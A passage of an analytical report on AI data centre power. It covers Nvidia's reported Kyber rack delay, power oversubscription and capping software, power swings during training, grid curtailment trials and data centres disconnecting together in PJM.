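Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, treats Nvidia's reply as a denial of the delay. But in the reply quoted by James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, Nvidia said its roadmap was intact and did not mention Kyber or a date. Nvidia could say the same if Rubin Ultra chips arrived in 2027 in the existing type of rack. Nine days after the report, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address Kyber, according to Shilov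 (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

After the report, shares in Ibiden, a Japanese board maker whose largest customer is Nvidia, fell by as much as 10%, and Kingboard Laminates fell 18% in Hong Kong. Many of the affected shares had risen several-fold during the year, and analysts attributed most of the fall to profit-taking. SemiAnalysis is probably right about the delay, because it named the part, the new date and the abandoned alternatives, and Nvidia addressed none of these in its reply. The dispute was unresolved in early December and will remain so until the first Kyber shipments.

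### Whether the delay reduces total computing

One Kyber rack holds 144 GPUs, as many as two ordinary racks. If the supply of chips and memory limits Nvidia's output, as it did for most of 2026, the Kyber delay changes where the chips go but not how many Nvidia can sell. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap or server production.

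The financial forecasts also suggest that total output will hold up. In the same month that it reported the delay, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's data centre computing revenue for the second half of the fiscal year to be 20% above Wall Street's forecasts, as The Next Web noted. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the following year. These forecasts are in dollars, so higher prices could offset a fall in the number of chips, but a large fall would be hard to offset.

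Cancelling the four-die chip probably won't reduce total computing much either, because Nvidia can put the same dies into twice as many two-die packages. If the larger package tended to warp, the switch would also waste fewer good dies. Owners would, however, need more boards and rack space for the same computing.

The delay limits how many GPUs can work together at full speed. A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format takes up 5 terabytes, which leaves plenty of room for individual users' data. A model with 40 trillion parameters would nearly fill the rack by itself, so an operator would have to spread it over several racks, and the links between racks are much slower. The original Kyber, with a terabyte in each package, would have held 144 terabytes.

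For most current models, 72 linked GPUs are enough. Developers of much larger models would get fewer tokens from each chip, or wait longer for them, even though the chips' peak speed is the same. Training is affected less, because developers can arrange the work so that the heaviest traffic stays within a rack. SemiAnalysis thinks this limit could help AMD's MI500X and Google's next chip for serving models, which may link larger groups of chips. Customers who switched to either would still add to the world's computing capacity.

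Better optics could eventually remove the reason for packing chips so tightly, since light loses little strength over the length of a building. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to use optical links between racks in the Feynman generation but to keep copper inside them, because copper is still a cheaper and more reliable way to link 144 GPUs. If they are right, optics will let Nvidia build larger groups of GPUs but won't make each rack easier to power or cool.

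## How much power software can recover inside a data centre

Data centre operators have traditionally used static provisioning, which permanently reserves for each rack the most power it could draw. This keeps the site within its limit even if all the racks peak at once. They rarely do, and the power one rack leaves unused can't be used by another. In Nvidia's example, a site has 540 kilowatts for its racks and leaves 170 unused, enough to run another rack.

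### Where the unused power comes from

A chip's power draw changes with its work. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that a GPU serving a language model draws 80% to 90% of its thermal design power during prefill, while it processes the user's input, but only 40% to 60% during decode, while it writes the answer. When it has no requests, it draws even less.

Servers can draw less power than their manufacturers' ratings, which leaves a further margin. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Latif and others in which H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts never drew more than 8.4 kilowatts, even while training models.

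The gap can be wider across a whole cluster. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements taken in 2021 from 448 GPUs at MIT. The GPUs together drew 31 kilowatts on average and 66 in their busiest minute. They were V100s, an older Nvidia chip rated at 250 watts or more, so static provisioning would have reserved at least 112 kilowatts. University machines probably sit idle more often than a company's, so the gap at a commercial site should be smaller.

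Operators can use this spare power through oversubscription, which means installing more equipment than the site could run if everything drew its maximum. They protect the site with power capping, which sets a limit on each chip and makes it slow its clock to stay under that limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes how large cloud companies already combine the two, relying on the caps to limit power during rare peaks.

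### How Nvidia's software moves power

Nvidia sells its approach under the name MaxLPS, for Maximum Land Power Shell. It combines a site design for 45 °C coolant, tuned power settings for common kinds of work, and Dynamic Power Software (DPS), which reassigns power while the site is running. The operator first gives DPS a model of the electrical system, from the utility feed down to the racks, servers and GPUs, with the power limit at each level. DPS then repeats a cycle:

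1. It reads the power draw of each GPU, rack and group of racks.
2. It compares this with what it has allocated, to find GPUs that are using less than they may.
3. It lowers the limits of those GPUs and raises the limits of others that could use more.
4. It checks that the whole group is within its approved budget, and adjusts the limits again if necessary.
5. If the available power falls, because of a fault, maintenance or a request from the grid, it applies the operator's emergency policy.

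A sample log in Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide for customers testing the software, shows one such cycle. Three GPUs were drawing 843, 816 and 905 watts, and DPS set their next limits at 985, 962 and 1,035 watts. These limits left each GPU 130 to 146 watts above its current draw, and the rest of its 1,200-watt maximum was available to other GPUs. The calculation took 0.68 seconds, and DPS then waited 5.32 seconds before starting again.

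A GPU can go from idle to full power in far less than six seconds. Since power caps stay in force between cycles, a GPU that suddenly gets more work hits its cap and slows down until DPS raises the cap. Circuit breakers also tolerate a short overload. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how much they tolerate at a Meta data centre. A panel that feeds a few racks can carry a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%. The main switchboards, which each supply up to three megawatts, may trip within a minute at only 15%.

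Nvidia promises only a "best-effort" response to emergencies and leaves the breakers and other protections under separate control. That is sensible because software that reads the wrong sensor or loses its network connection could otherwise overload a building. Meta's own system has a fail-safe that returns a server to a power limit safe for the whole site if it loses contact with the controller.

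### Nvidia's 100-megawatt example

In Nvidia's August 2026 power budget for a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other overhead take 20 megawatts, and losses in the racks take 10. Failures, restarts and saving progress take the equivalent of another 10, which leaves 60 megawatts for AI work.

The number of racks this supports depends on how much power the operator reserves for each one. Nvidia gives 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack at MaxP, the highest GPU power setting. In an inference test with the model DeepSeek R1, the company reduced the power it reserved for such a rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts, which makes room for 35% more racks. In a test of the older GB200 racks running Kimi K2.5, it reduced the reserved power from 125 to 90 kilowatts, which makes room for 39% more. Nvidia reports that throughput held up in both tests.

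| Power reserved per Vera Rubin rack | Racks in 60 MW | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 227 kW, the highest setting | 264 | 19,000 |
| 136 kW, before MaxLPS in the test | 441 | 31,800 |
| 101 kW, with MaxLPS in the test | 594 | 42,800 |

From top to bottom, the number of racks rises 2.25-fold, but most of the increase comes from reserving 136 kilowatts per rack instead of 227 before the test begins. That lower figure assumes that a rack serving users will not need its full power, and Nvidia doesn't explain how it chose it. On the GB200, Nvidia started from 125 kilowatts, the full reservation for one rack in its pilot guide, so the 35% and the 39% measure different things.

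Dividing 60 megawatts by a rack's reservation also gives only a rough estimate. The 227 kilowatts probably already include losses within the rack, and a rack still needs its reservation while a job restarts. Without the deductions for losses and restarts, 80 megawatts would support 352, 588 or 792 racks, before allowing for the power that the network and storage need.

The same month at Hot Chips, a chip industry conference, Nvidia presented a figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts, which works out at about 556 racks. That is close to the 594 in the table, but this may be a coincidence. If Nvidia's figure includes the 40% gain, a conventional site would hold about 397 racks, which need 90 megawatts at 227 kilowatts each. Spreading the same 90 megawatts over 556 racks gives each one 162 kilowatts, far more than the 101 in the test. If so, Nvidia planned the site more cautiously than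 its test result would allow.

The company also expects those 40,000 GPUs to deliver up to 2 zettaFLOPS (2 × 10^21 operations a second) in 4-bit inference, which is 40,000 times the peak speed of one chip. But at the highest setting, 556 racks would need 126 megawatts, more than the entire site has, so the GPUs could not all run at full power at once. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* also treats the performance figures as estimates and predicts that real work will achieve much less.

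#### Testing the 40%

The claim that MaxLPS allows "up to 40% more" Rubin GPUs is a projection that assumes the site can use 45 °C coolant. In the pilot guide, Nvidia treats 40% only as a starting point for experiments. The guide compares three racks running without DPS to four running with it under the same power limit, so the four racks can average only 75% of their maximum power.

Nvidia acknowledges in the guide that this comparison can't separate the benefit of moving power around from the benefit of running more chips at lower power. The difference matters to a buyer because an operator can set a fixed power cap on a GPU without new software. A fairer test of DPS would compare it with four racks under a fixed 75% cap.

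Requests can also wait longer even when throughput is stable. Suppose a power limit cuts a service's capacity from 100 requests a second to 90. If 80 arrive each second, the service still completes all of them, though some wait a little longer. If 95 arrive, the queue grows by five every second. Nvidia's suggested pass marks allow the wait for the first token to rise by about 20% at the 95th percentile and 50% at the 99th.

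### How much room inference leaves

Other groups have also found spare power in inference. Pratyush Patel and others measured power use in cloud data centres. According to a summary by Vercellino and colleagues, peak demand left about 21% of the provisioned power unused during inference but only 3% during training. A 21% gap would by itself allow 27% more servers. POLCA, a power-capping system from Patel's group, raised the increase to about 30% by slowing some servers during rare peaks.

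Wilkins and colleagues found much more spare capacity in a simulation. They measured the power draw of GPU servers under different loads, then combined the results with a day of real requests to Microsoft's Azure service. In their example, a row of racks has a 600-kilowatt limit, and each rack holds four servers with eight A100s each, the generation before the H100. Static provisioning allows 23 racks, but those would draw only about 250 kilowatts at their peak. The row could hold 57 racks if it were provisioned for the modelled demand.

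The result depends on when the racks are busy. The researchers gave each server a randomly shifted copy of the traffic, so bursts on one rack tended to fall in quiet moments on another. They warn that the safe number would drop if requests arrived everywhere at once. AI agents could cause this, since one finished step can set off several new requests. *PowerSlider* (2026) also found that rare bursts determine the peak power of inference, and that these bursts still appeared in traffic from a whole cluster.

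Much of the spare power in this simulation exists because servers are waiting for requests. An operator could fill that time with less urgent work, which would get more from the same chips but use up the spare power. While chips are scarcer than power, as they were for most of 2026, keeping them busy is the better choice. Oversubscription becomes more valuable when an operator has chips in storage and no power for them.

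Power caps work well only within a certain range. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested limits from 300 to 600 watts on Blackwell GPUs. When the GPUs answered a single request, they produced about 48 tokens a second at every limit from 400 watts up, because memory speed limited them. At 300 watts, their speed fell by a factor of 3.1, and each token took 2.5 times as much energy as at 400 watts. But with four new requests arriving every second, the 300-watt limit used 4% less energy per token than the 400-watt one. An operator therefore has to know the workload before choosing a cap. The point at which GPUs suddenly slow down also changes from one generation to the next, according to *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026).

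### Training at Meta

Training leaves little power unused, but operators can still gain by running more chips more slowly. The best evidence comes from Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200 GPUs, which has 150 megawatts of power. Its engineers planned for pre-training, the most power-hungry use. They started from this relation:

**cluster throughput = (power budget ÷ power per GPU) × performance per GPU**

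Lowering each GPU's power limit lets more GPUs fit within the same power budget but reduces the performance of each one. Meta projects that a GPU limited to 1,000 watts instead of 1,200 would lose 5% of its performance, and one limited to 900 watts would lose 12%. The whole cluster would gain 9% at 1,000 watts and 6% at 900, so the best limit is somewhere near 1,000 watts. GPUs lose little performance at first because part of the work depends on memory or the network. Memory speed is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, but 15% lower at 800.

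Meta chose 960 watts. This reduced the chip's limit by 20% but the power budget of a rack by only 12%, since processors, switches and network cards need as much as before. The plan allowed 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and about 11% more throughput. (The layout of the network then limited the actual number to 83,000.)

After installation, the engineers found that the sensors in the racks' power supplies read too high. Correcting for this let them raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which added 2% to 3%. Software called Dimmer added about 2% more. It averages each electrical device's draw over seven seconds and starts lowering GPU limits when the average reaches 97% of what the device can carry. In one trial, a one-minute surge left low-priority GPUs capped, and therefore slower, for another six minutes.

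Meta gained about 14% in total. Most of that gain is relative to a 1,200-watt cluster that Meta never built, so it rests on projections. But Ardestani and colleagues had no power software to sell, so their result is a better guide for training than Nvidia's 35% to 40%.

They also identified a limit that software can't remove. Some of Meta's main switchboards have plenty of spare capacity and others almost none, because different kinds of rack sit in different places. The average spare capacity is about 160 kilowatts, but 13% of the switchboards have less than 50. Spare power on one switchboard can't reach a rack on another. In a large training job every GPU has to wait for the slowest, so the switchboard with the least spare power limits the speed of the whole job. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5% to 10% of the site's power unusable, and moving the GPU racks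 to correct it would mean re-laying much of the optical fibre.

### Power swings in synchronized training

A training job's average power draw can be well below its peak and still leave no power for other racks. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why.

Training proceeds in short rounds. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results and update the model before any can continue. The GPUs draw close to their maximum power while calculating and may drop close to idle power during the exchange. Because they do this in step, tens of thousands of GPUs can make a site's demand rise and fall by tens of megawatts, in cycles lasting from about one second to tens of seconds. When one rack has spare power, neighbouring racks running the same job do too. Many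 dips also end before a six-second control loop could reassign the power.

These swings can also disturb the grid. Nvidia estimates that power plants take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings are a further danger because grids have natural frequencies at which small, regular pushes can build up into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the variation in power during a real training job occurred at between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines can oscillate at below one cycle a second, neighbouring generators at about one to 2.5, and the shafts of large turbines at about seven or more.

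In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida caused power swings of about 200 megawatts, which continued until operators took the plant out of service. The swings caused no serious disruption, but the largest training jobs could soon produce swings of that size. Inference does not create similar patterns, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

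#### Filling the dips

The quickest remedy is to give the GPUs dummy work whenever their power drops. Microsoft's version, Firefly, runs extra matrix multiplications and slows the real job by less than 5%. It needs many processor cores to check the GPUs every millisecond. Meta runs a similar program continuously, which slows the job by less than 3%. The program can draw nearly 800 watts on each GPU and does less when it detects that the training job needs the circuits.

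GB200 chips can smooth power swings in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits on how fast power may rise or fall. In a simulation based on a real training job, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Even that may not satisfy a utility with strict limits on power swings. The minimum can't go above 90%, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so a 100-megawatt job could still swing by 20 megawatts.

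The hardware feature also wears out with use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that the feature lasts one to two years and recommends a software method instead. Choukse and colleagues considered the feature's expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but wanted evidence from real training jobs.

#### Storing energy instead

A battery or capacitor can lower the peak, with little wasted energy, by charging during the dips and discharging during the peaks. Suppose a job draws 100 megawatts for four fifths of the time and 30 megawatts for the rest. Its average is 86 megawatts, so with perfect storage the operator could reserve 14% less power or run 16% more racks. Storage could therefore recover power during training that software alone cannot.

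Real storage is less effective. Slower power swings require the equipment to hold more energy, and the start or end of a job requires far more than a single dip. The capacitors in Nvidia's power racks hold enough energy for 65 milliseconds of full output, so they can cover the fastest changes but not a one-second dip. Choukse and colleagues recommend using storage in the racks for the regular swings, and GPU controls for starts, stops and whenever the storage runs out.

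### What an operator has to build first

Nvidia still labels DPS a developer preview and advises customers not to use it in production except in an authorised collaboration. The 35% and 39% figures come from the company's own tests and have not been confirmed in ordinary operation.

Builders have to do most of the preparation before construction. Since DPS may send full power to any rack, Nvidia tells them to size the wiring and cooling at each rack for the highest GPU setting. They can size the building's main water loop for a lower setting, called MaxQ, which gives the best performance per watt. The network and floor also need room for every rack the site might hold. For the 100-megawatt site, that could mean about 556 rack positions instead of 397.

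Some of those positions may stay empty for years. Nvidia suggests that a site used mainly for training should start with fewer racks and add more as its work shifts to inference. If that shift never happens, the owner will have paid for space, pipes and network capacity but not gained the extra computing. At an existing site, the software may find spare power where there is no room or cooling for another rack.

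### How many months the gain is worth

An operator can make this gain only once. After the power that racks reserve matches what they use, better software can recover very little more, while demand for computing keeps growing. The time it takes that growth to absorb a gain is:

**months = 12 × log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth)**

The table uses the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing that Epoch AI has measured for new chips. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, power has to grow about 1.8-fold a year. The last column shows how long each gain would postpone the need for new power if power demand grows at that rate.

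| Gain | More computing from the same power | Months of growth in computing | Months of growth in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's projection for Vera Rubin | 40% | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Nvidia's inference test on Vera Rubin | 35% | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Meta's training cluster | 14% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Unused power in training, without slower chips | 3% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If half the world's AI power went to inference and produced 35% more computing, and the other half went to training and produced 14% more, total computing would rise by about a quarter, equal to three months' growth. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every site starts with static provisioning and changes at once, but Meta and other large companies already run their chips below maximum power or oversubscribe their power.

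For a single owner, the gain can be worth much more than three months. Fitting 35% more racks into a one-gigawatt site is equivalent to adding 350 megawatts of supply, which could take more than four years if the site needs a new transmission line.

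## Whether adjustable demand gets data centres connected sooner

Utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. Engineers studying a new data centre usually assume it will draw full power during those hours, and many of the upgrades the site has to wait for result from that assumption. A data centre that agreed to cut its draw when the grid was strained might connect before the upgrades were finished, or without them. Planners call such a consumer flexible and call each cut a curtailment.

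Emerald AI, a start-up that sells software for adjusting data centres' power demand, formed an alliance with Google and Nvidia in September 2026 to promote this flexibility. In Nvidia's announcement, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, Parker (2026) wrote that flexibility could bring "faster, larger connections" for AI sites.

### The Duke estimate

The most cited estimate of the potential comes from Duke University. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid regions that cover 95% of US peak demand. Average demand in these regions was only 53% of the peak. For each region, the researchers took the highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new demand to every hour and calculated how much of it would have to be cut:

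**cut = existing demand + new demand − highest past demand for the season**

A negative result means no cut is needed. The researchers raised the new demand until the cuts reached a chosen share of the energy the new consumers could use in a year. The table gives their results and the average depth of a cut, calculated from the other columns.

| Share of yearly energy given up | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average depth of cut | Average length of cut |
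|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 26% | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 25% | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 24% | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 24% | 4.5 hours |

Some hours need much deeper cuts than the average. In the 0.5% case, about 71 of the 177 hours need a cut of more than 25%, and 22 need a cut of more than half. In the record hour, existing demand already equals the limit, so the new consumers would have to switch off completely. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites the Duke study to support the claim that cutting power by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for 100 GW. But a data centre that can give up only a quarter of its power would need batteries or generators to cover the rest of any deeper cut, unless the region had spare power plants beyond those needed for its past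 peak. Most regions do have such a reserve, which the Duke researchers left out of their calculation.

Norris and colleagues also left out transmission, although the lines into places where data centres cluster may already be full. They left out limits on how quickly power plants can start and change their output, too. They call their result a first-order estimate and do not claim that the US can meet new demand without building plants and lines. All new consumers in a region also have to share the same spare capacity, which in the 0.5% case is about 18 GW in PJM and 10 GW in Texas. Demand growth since 2024 has already used some of it.

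Real emergencies can last much longer than the averages in the table. During a heat wave on 3 July 2026, PJM called on customers it pays to cut demand. According to PJM (2026), the first cuts began at noon and the last ended at 9 p.m. PJM expected the cuts to total about 5 GW, after 6.1 GW the day before.

### How software decides what to slow

Emerald AI's software, Conductor, receives an instruction specifying how much to cut power, when to start, how long the cut should last, and how quickly power should fall and recover. It then works out which jobs can run on less power. In the company's first trial, in Phoenix, each job belonged to one of four tiers. The strictest tier allowed no slowdown, while the others allowed reductions of up to 10%, 25% or 50% in average throughput over three to six hours.

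The software can reduce power use within a site in three ways. It can cap the power of the GPUs, which takes effect almost at once and lets the job continue more slowly. It can pause a job, which cuts power use further but requires saving the job's progress first. Or it can take some GPUs away from a job and let the job continue on the rest. A simulator predicts how much power each option would save and how much it would slow the job, and Conductor chooses a combination that meets the target without breaking any job's limit.

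Data centres may be able to reduce their power demand with several combinations of policy and control method. A "greedy" policy slows the most flexible jobs as much as possible, so fewer customers notice. A "fair" policy spreads the slowdown over all jobs in proportion to what they can tolerate. Colangelo and colleagues found that greedily pausing jobs affected the fewest jobs, while fairly capping GPUs gave the best average throughput.

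### The trials

The Phoenix trial took place in May 2025 on 256 A100 GPUs in an Oracle data centre. On two days of high demand, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to recover. The researchers ran 33 experiments with a total of 212 jobs, and every job stayed within its limit. They chose the jobs and tiers after consulting industry partners, and measured each job's power use in advance. The software was allowed to slow the work on 56% to 100% of the servers, depending on the mix of jobs. The 25% cut was in GPU power, so the percentage cut for the whole building was probably smaller.

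The second trial was a harder test because, unlike in the first, the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, the British grid company National Grid, Nvidia and Oracle, describes the trial, which used a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in London. For five days the cluster fine-tuned models, trained models that handle images as well as text, and ran batch inference, in which a model works through a stored list of requests.

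National Grid and EPRI sent the cluster 22 requests based on past events, some without warning. In a replay of a 2019 emergency that followed a lightning strike, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut power by 40% in about a minute. It also held cuts of 10% to 40% for between two and ten hours, which would have been long enough for PJM's call on 3 July. The cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets.

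The software capped or delayed the lower-priority jobs, and Williams and colleagues report that high-priority jobs ran at nearly full throughput. None of the jobs they list for London served live users, who would notice a delay much sooner than the owner of a batch job.

The same paper describes a test of moving such work between cities. Two clusters of 80 H100s each, in Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, shared a stream of artificial requests. When the researchers limited each Ashburn GPU to 375 watts for three hours, the system sent about 10% of the traffic to Chicago. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first token. The Chicago cluster's power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts, so moving requests helps only if the second city has power and chips to spare.

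The trials show that the method works on small clusters with a suitable mix of jobs. They did not test whether flexibility gets a data centre connected sooner, because every cluster was in a data centre that was already connected.

### From 130 kilowatts to a gigawatt

A one-gigawatt site is about 7,700 times the size of the London cluster. Its operator would have far more jobs to choose from, which should make steady cuts easier. But a single training run might occupy most of the site, and its GPUs have to work in step, so pausing some of them could hold up the rest. The operator would have to slow or pause the whole run.

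*Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (Zhou and Cavraro, 2026) lists how much speed a GPU loses at each power cap. Based on those figures, using caps alone to cut a site's total power by a quarter would slow training by about a third, because the GPUs would have to make the whole cut while the rest of the server drew as much as before. Over three hours, the developer would lose about one hour of progress.

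The best evidence on a large fleet comes from China. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs run by Alibaba and estimated that they needed 55.8 megawatts, including cooling. Low-priority jobs used about a fifth of the power that went to computing work. Since a paused GPU still draws idle power, stopping all these jobs would have saved only 3.55 megawatts on average, or 6.35% of the total.

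A grid operator needs an amount it can rely on, which is smaller still. With 95% reliability, the fleet could have offered 2.51 megawatts for one hour, 2.32 for four hours or 1.95 for a day. At the same reliability, a gigawatt site with the same mix of work could cut its demand by about 42 megawatts for four hours, while a 25% cut would require 250. Combining clusters has limited benefit because their workloads tend to rise and fall together.

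Li's estimate isn't directly comparable with the trial results because it includes only jobs that Alibaba already treats as safe to interrupt. Another 33% of the computing power went to high-priority training and batch inference, which Emerald AI's software might have slowed. Li also worked from records of GPU activity rather than measuring power directly, and another company's fleet could have a different mix of jobs. Even so, 6% is probably closer to what an owner would give up without customers complaining, and 25% closer to what is possible if customers agree to slower service.

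Li also used demand in the southern part of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central US, to estimate how much more data centre capacity could connect if it were flexible. In a rough calculation that ignored transmission limits, the region had room for 1.68 GW of inflexible data centres. Flexibility like Alibaba's added only 0.13 GW, while the ability to cut power use by 20% added 0.42 GW and the ability to switch off completely added 1.37 GW. Most of the potential in the Duke study therefore depends on deep cuts that no trial has attempted.

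### Whether owners will let chips sit idle

The cost of a cut depends mainly on the value of the computing lost:

**cost per megawatt-hour = value of computing lost per hour ÷ megawatts saved**

Zhou and Cavraro value an hour on an H100 at $2, near the rental price. In their model, a GPU in training draws 595 watts and the site uses another 10% for cooling and losses. The table applies the formula to their power caps.

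| Action on one H100 in training | Computing lost | Power saved at the site | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 525 watts | 4% | 77 watts | $1,040 |
| Cap at 455 watts | 12% | 154 watts | $1,560 |
| Cap at 315 watts | 38% | 308 watts | $2,470 |
| Pause the job and leave the GPU idle | 100% | 798 watts | $2,510 |

Electricity is almost never worth that much. S&P Global reports that PJM's main benchmark price for the next day's peak hours reached a summer record of $479 per megawatt-hour for 2 July 2026, and an all-time record of $890 in a winter storm that January. Even at the all-time record price, an owner whose chips are fully booked would lose money by pausing them. Pausing costs much less if the work can run later on chips that would otherwise be idle, but Alibaba's fleet had very few idle chips.

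The simulation by Zhou and Cavraro also shows that flexibility saves little money at ordinary electricity prices. They modelled 210,000 GPUs at three sites in California, using electricity prices from every day of 2025. The owner could choose when and where to run jobs but had to complete the same work, whereas the trials tested how far a cluster could cut its power use on request. The best schedule saved 6.3% of the energy cost, or $4.1 million a year, which is about $19 per GPU, or ten hours of revenue from an H100.

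Most of the saving, 3.8 percentage points, came from spreading the work over more GPUs at lower power, which would have saved as much whatever the electricity price. Moving jobs to cheaper hours added 2.3 points, and moving work between sites added 0.2, partly because prices within one state tend to move together. From July to September, shifting work in time saved only about 1%. It also raised the average daily peak to 216 megawatts, from 192 under the schedule that ignored prices, because the owner ran more jobs around midday, when solar power is cheap. A scheme that rewards data centres for following prices could therefore increase the load on local lines.

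An earlier connection is worth far more than curtailment would cost. If a one-gigawatt site gave up 0.5% of its yearly energy, as in the Duke study's 98 GW case, it would lose 43,800 megawatt-hours. At $2,500 per megawatt-hour, that would cost about $110 million a year, while leaving the site's equipment idle for a year costs $7 billion or more. Owners should therefore be willing to accept curtailment if it brings the site into service even a few weeks sooner. Most of that incentive disappears once the upgrades are complete and the site can have uninterrupted service.

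Data centre owners can trade adjustable demand for an earlier connection only where someone offers that deal. Norris and colleagues list early schemes in Texas and California, and Williams and colleagues note that a federal order of December 2025 led some grid operators to revise their terms for interruptible service. In PJM, where waits are among the longest, federal regulators rejected most of such a plan in October 2026.

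### Batteries and generators

A battery lets the site reduce its draw from the grid while the chips keep working, so it can provide the deep cuts that software cannot. The main difficulty is duration. On 3 July, a four-hour battery carrying the full site from noon would have been empty by four o'clock, five hours before the call ended. Running a one-gigawatt site through a nine-hour call would take 9 gigawatt-hours of storage, which at $200 a kilowatt-hour would cost $1.8 billion, or 3% to 4% of the price of the site. If software cut demand by a quarter throughout, the battery could be a quarter smaller, saving $450 million.

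Verrus, a start-up that came out of Google's parent company, plans data centres with large batteries in place of diesel generators. Roberts (2026) reports in *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center* that Verrus has not yet built one, and that both of its proposed sites, in Michigan and Oregon, face strong local opposition.

Most data centres already have diesel generators, which can run for as long as fuel arrives. But they pollute, and regulators often limit their running hours. Econdash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* (2026) describes smoke over a Digital Realty site in Ashburn as its generators ran during the July heat wave. If a region connected many gigawatts of data centres because they had diesel backup, their exhaust would peak on the hottest days, when the air is often already bad.

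### When data centres leave the grid together

Backup power can also harm the grid if many sites switch to it without warning. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a fault struck a 230-kilovolt transmission line in northern Virginia, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes it as PJM's largest such event, after earlier ones in July 2024 and February 2025. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that the sites left the grid in two waves and that demand across PJM fell from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205.

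The surplus was nearly as much power as four large reactors produce, and a surplus raises frequency and voltage. If they rise too far, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which can cause a blackout. In this case, PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. McLaughlin of Reuters wrote that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago, and quoted the utility, Dominion, as saying that it stabilized the system within minutes.

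Wharton thinks the likely cause was how data centres respond to voltage dips, which the new Texas standard addresses. Switching to batteries is sensible for one building, but dozens of neighbouring buildings with similar equipment may all switch at once in response to the same dip.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, had investigated the 2024 event, in which about 1,500 megawatts disconnected. Repeated attempts to restart a damaged line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many backup systems counted the dips, and after three within a minute they stayed off the grid until someone reconnected them by hand. Savalia (2026) argues in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that this investigation had already given the industry the warning it needed.

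Regulators were working on rules before the 2026 event. In mid-July, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC has also issued an alert requiring action on sudden losses of data centre demand (Utility Dive, *Trendline on Reliability*). NERC's proposed standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Patel 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

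The central requirement in this debate is "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a voltage dip. Cooper (2026) reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open in November. Cooper, whose company sells battery systems to data centres, takes this as proof that firm rules need not slow construction. The evidence is weak, because there are only a few such sites and none has yet experienced a serious fault. In northern Virginia, several gigawatts of older data centres could still disconnect together until their owners change the settings or replace the equipment.

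## Whether software can keep very large clusters busy

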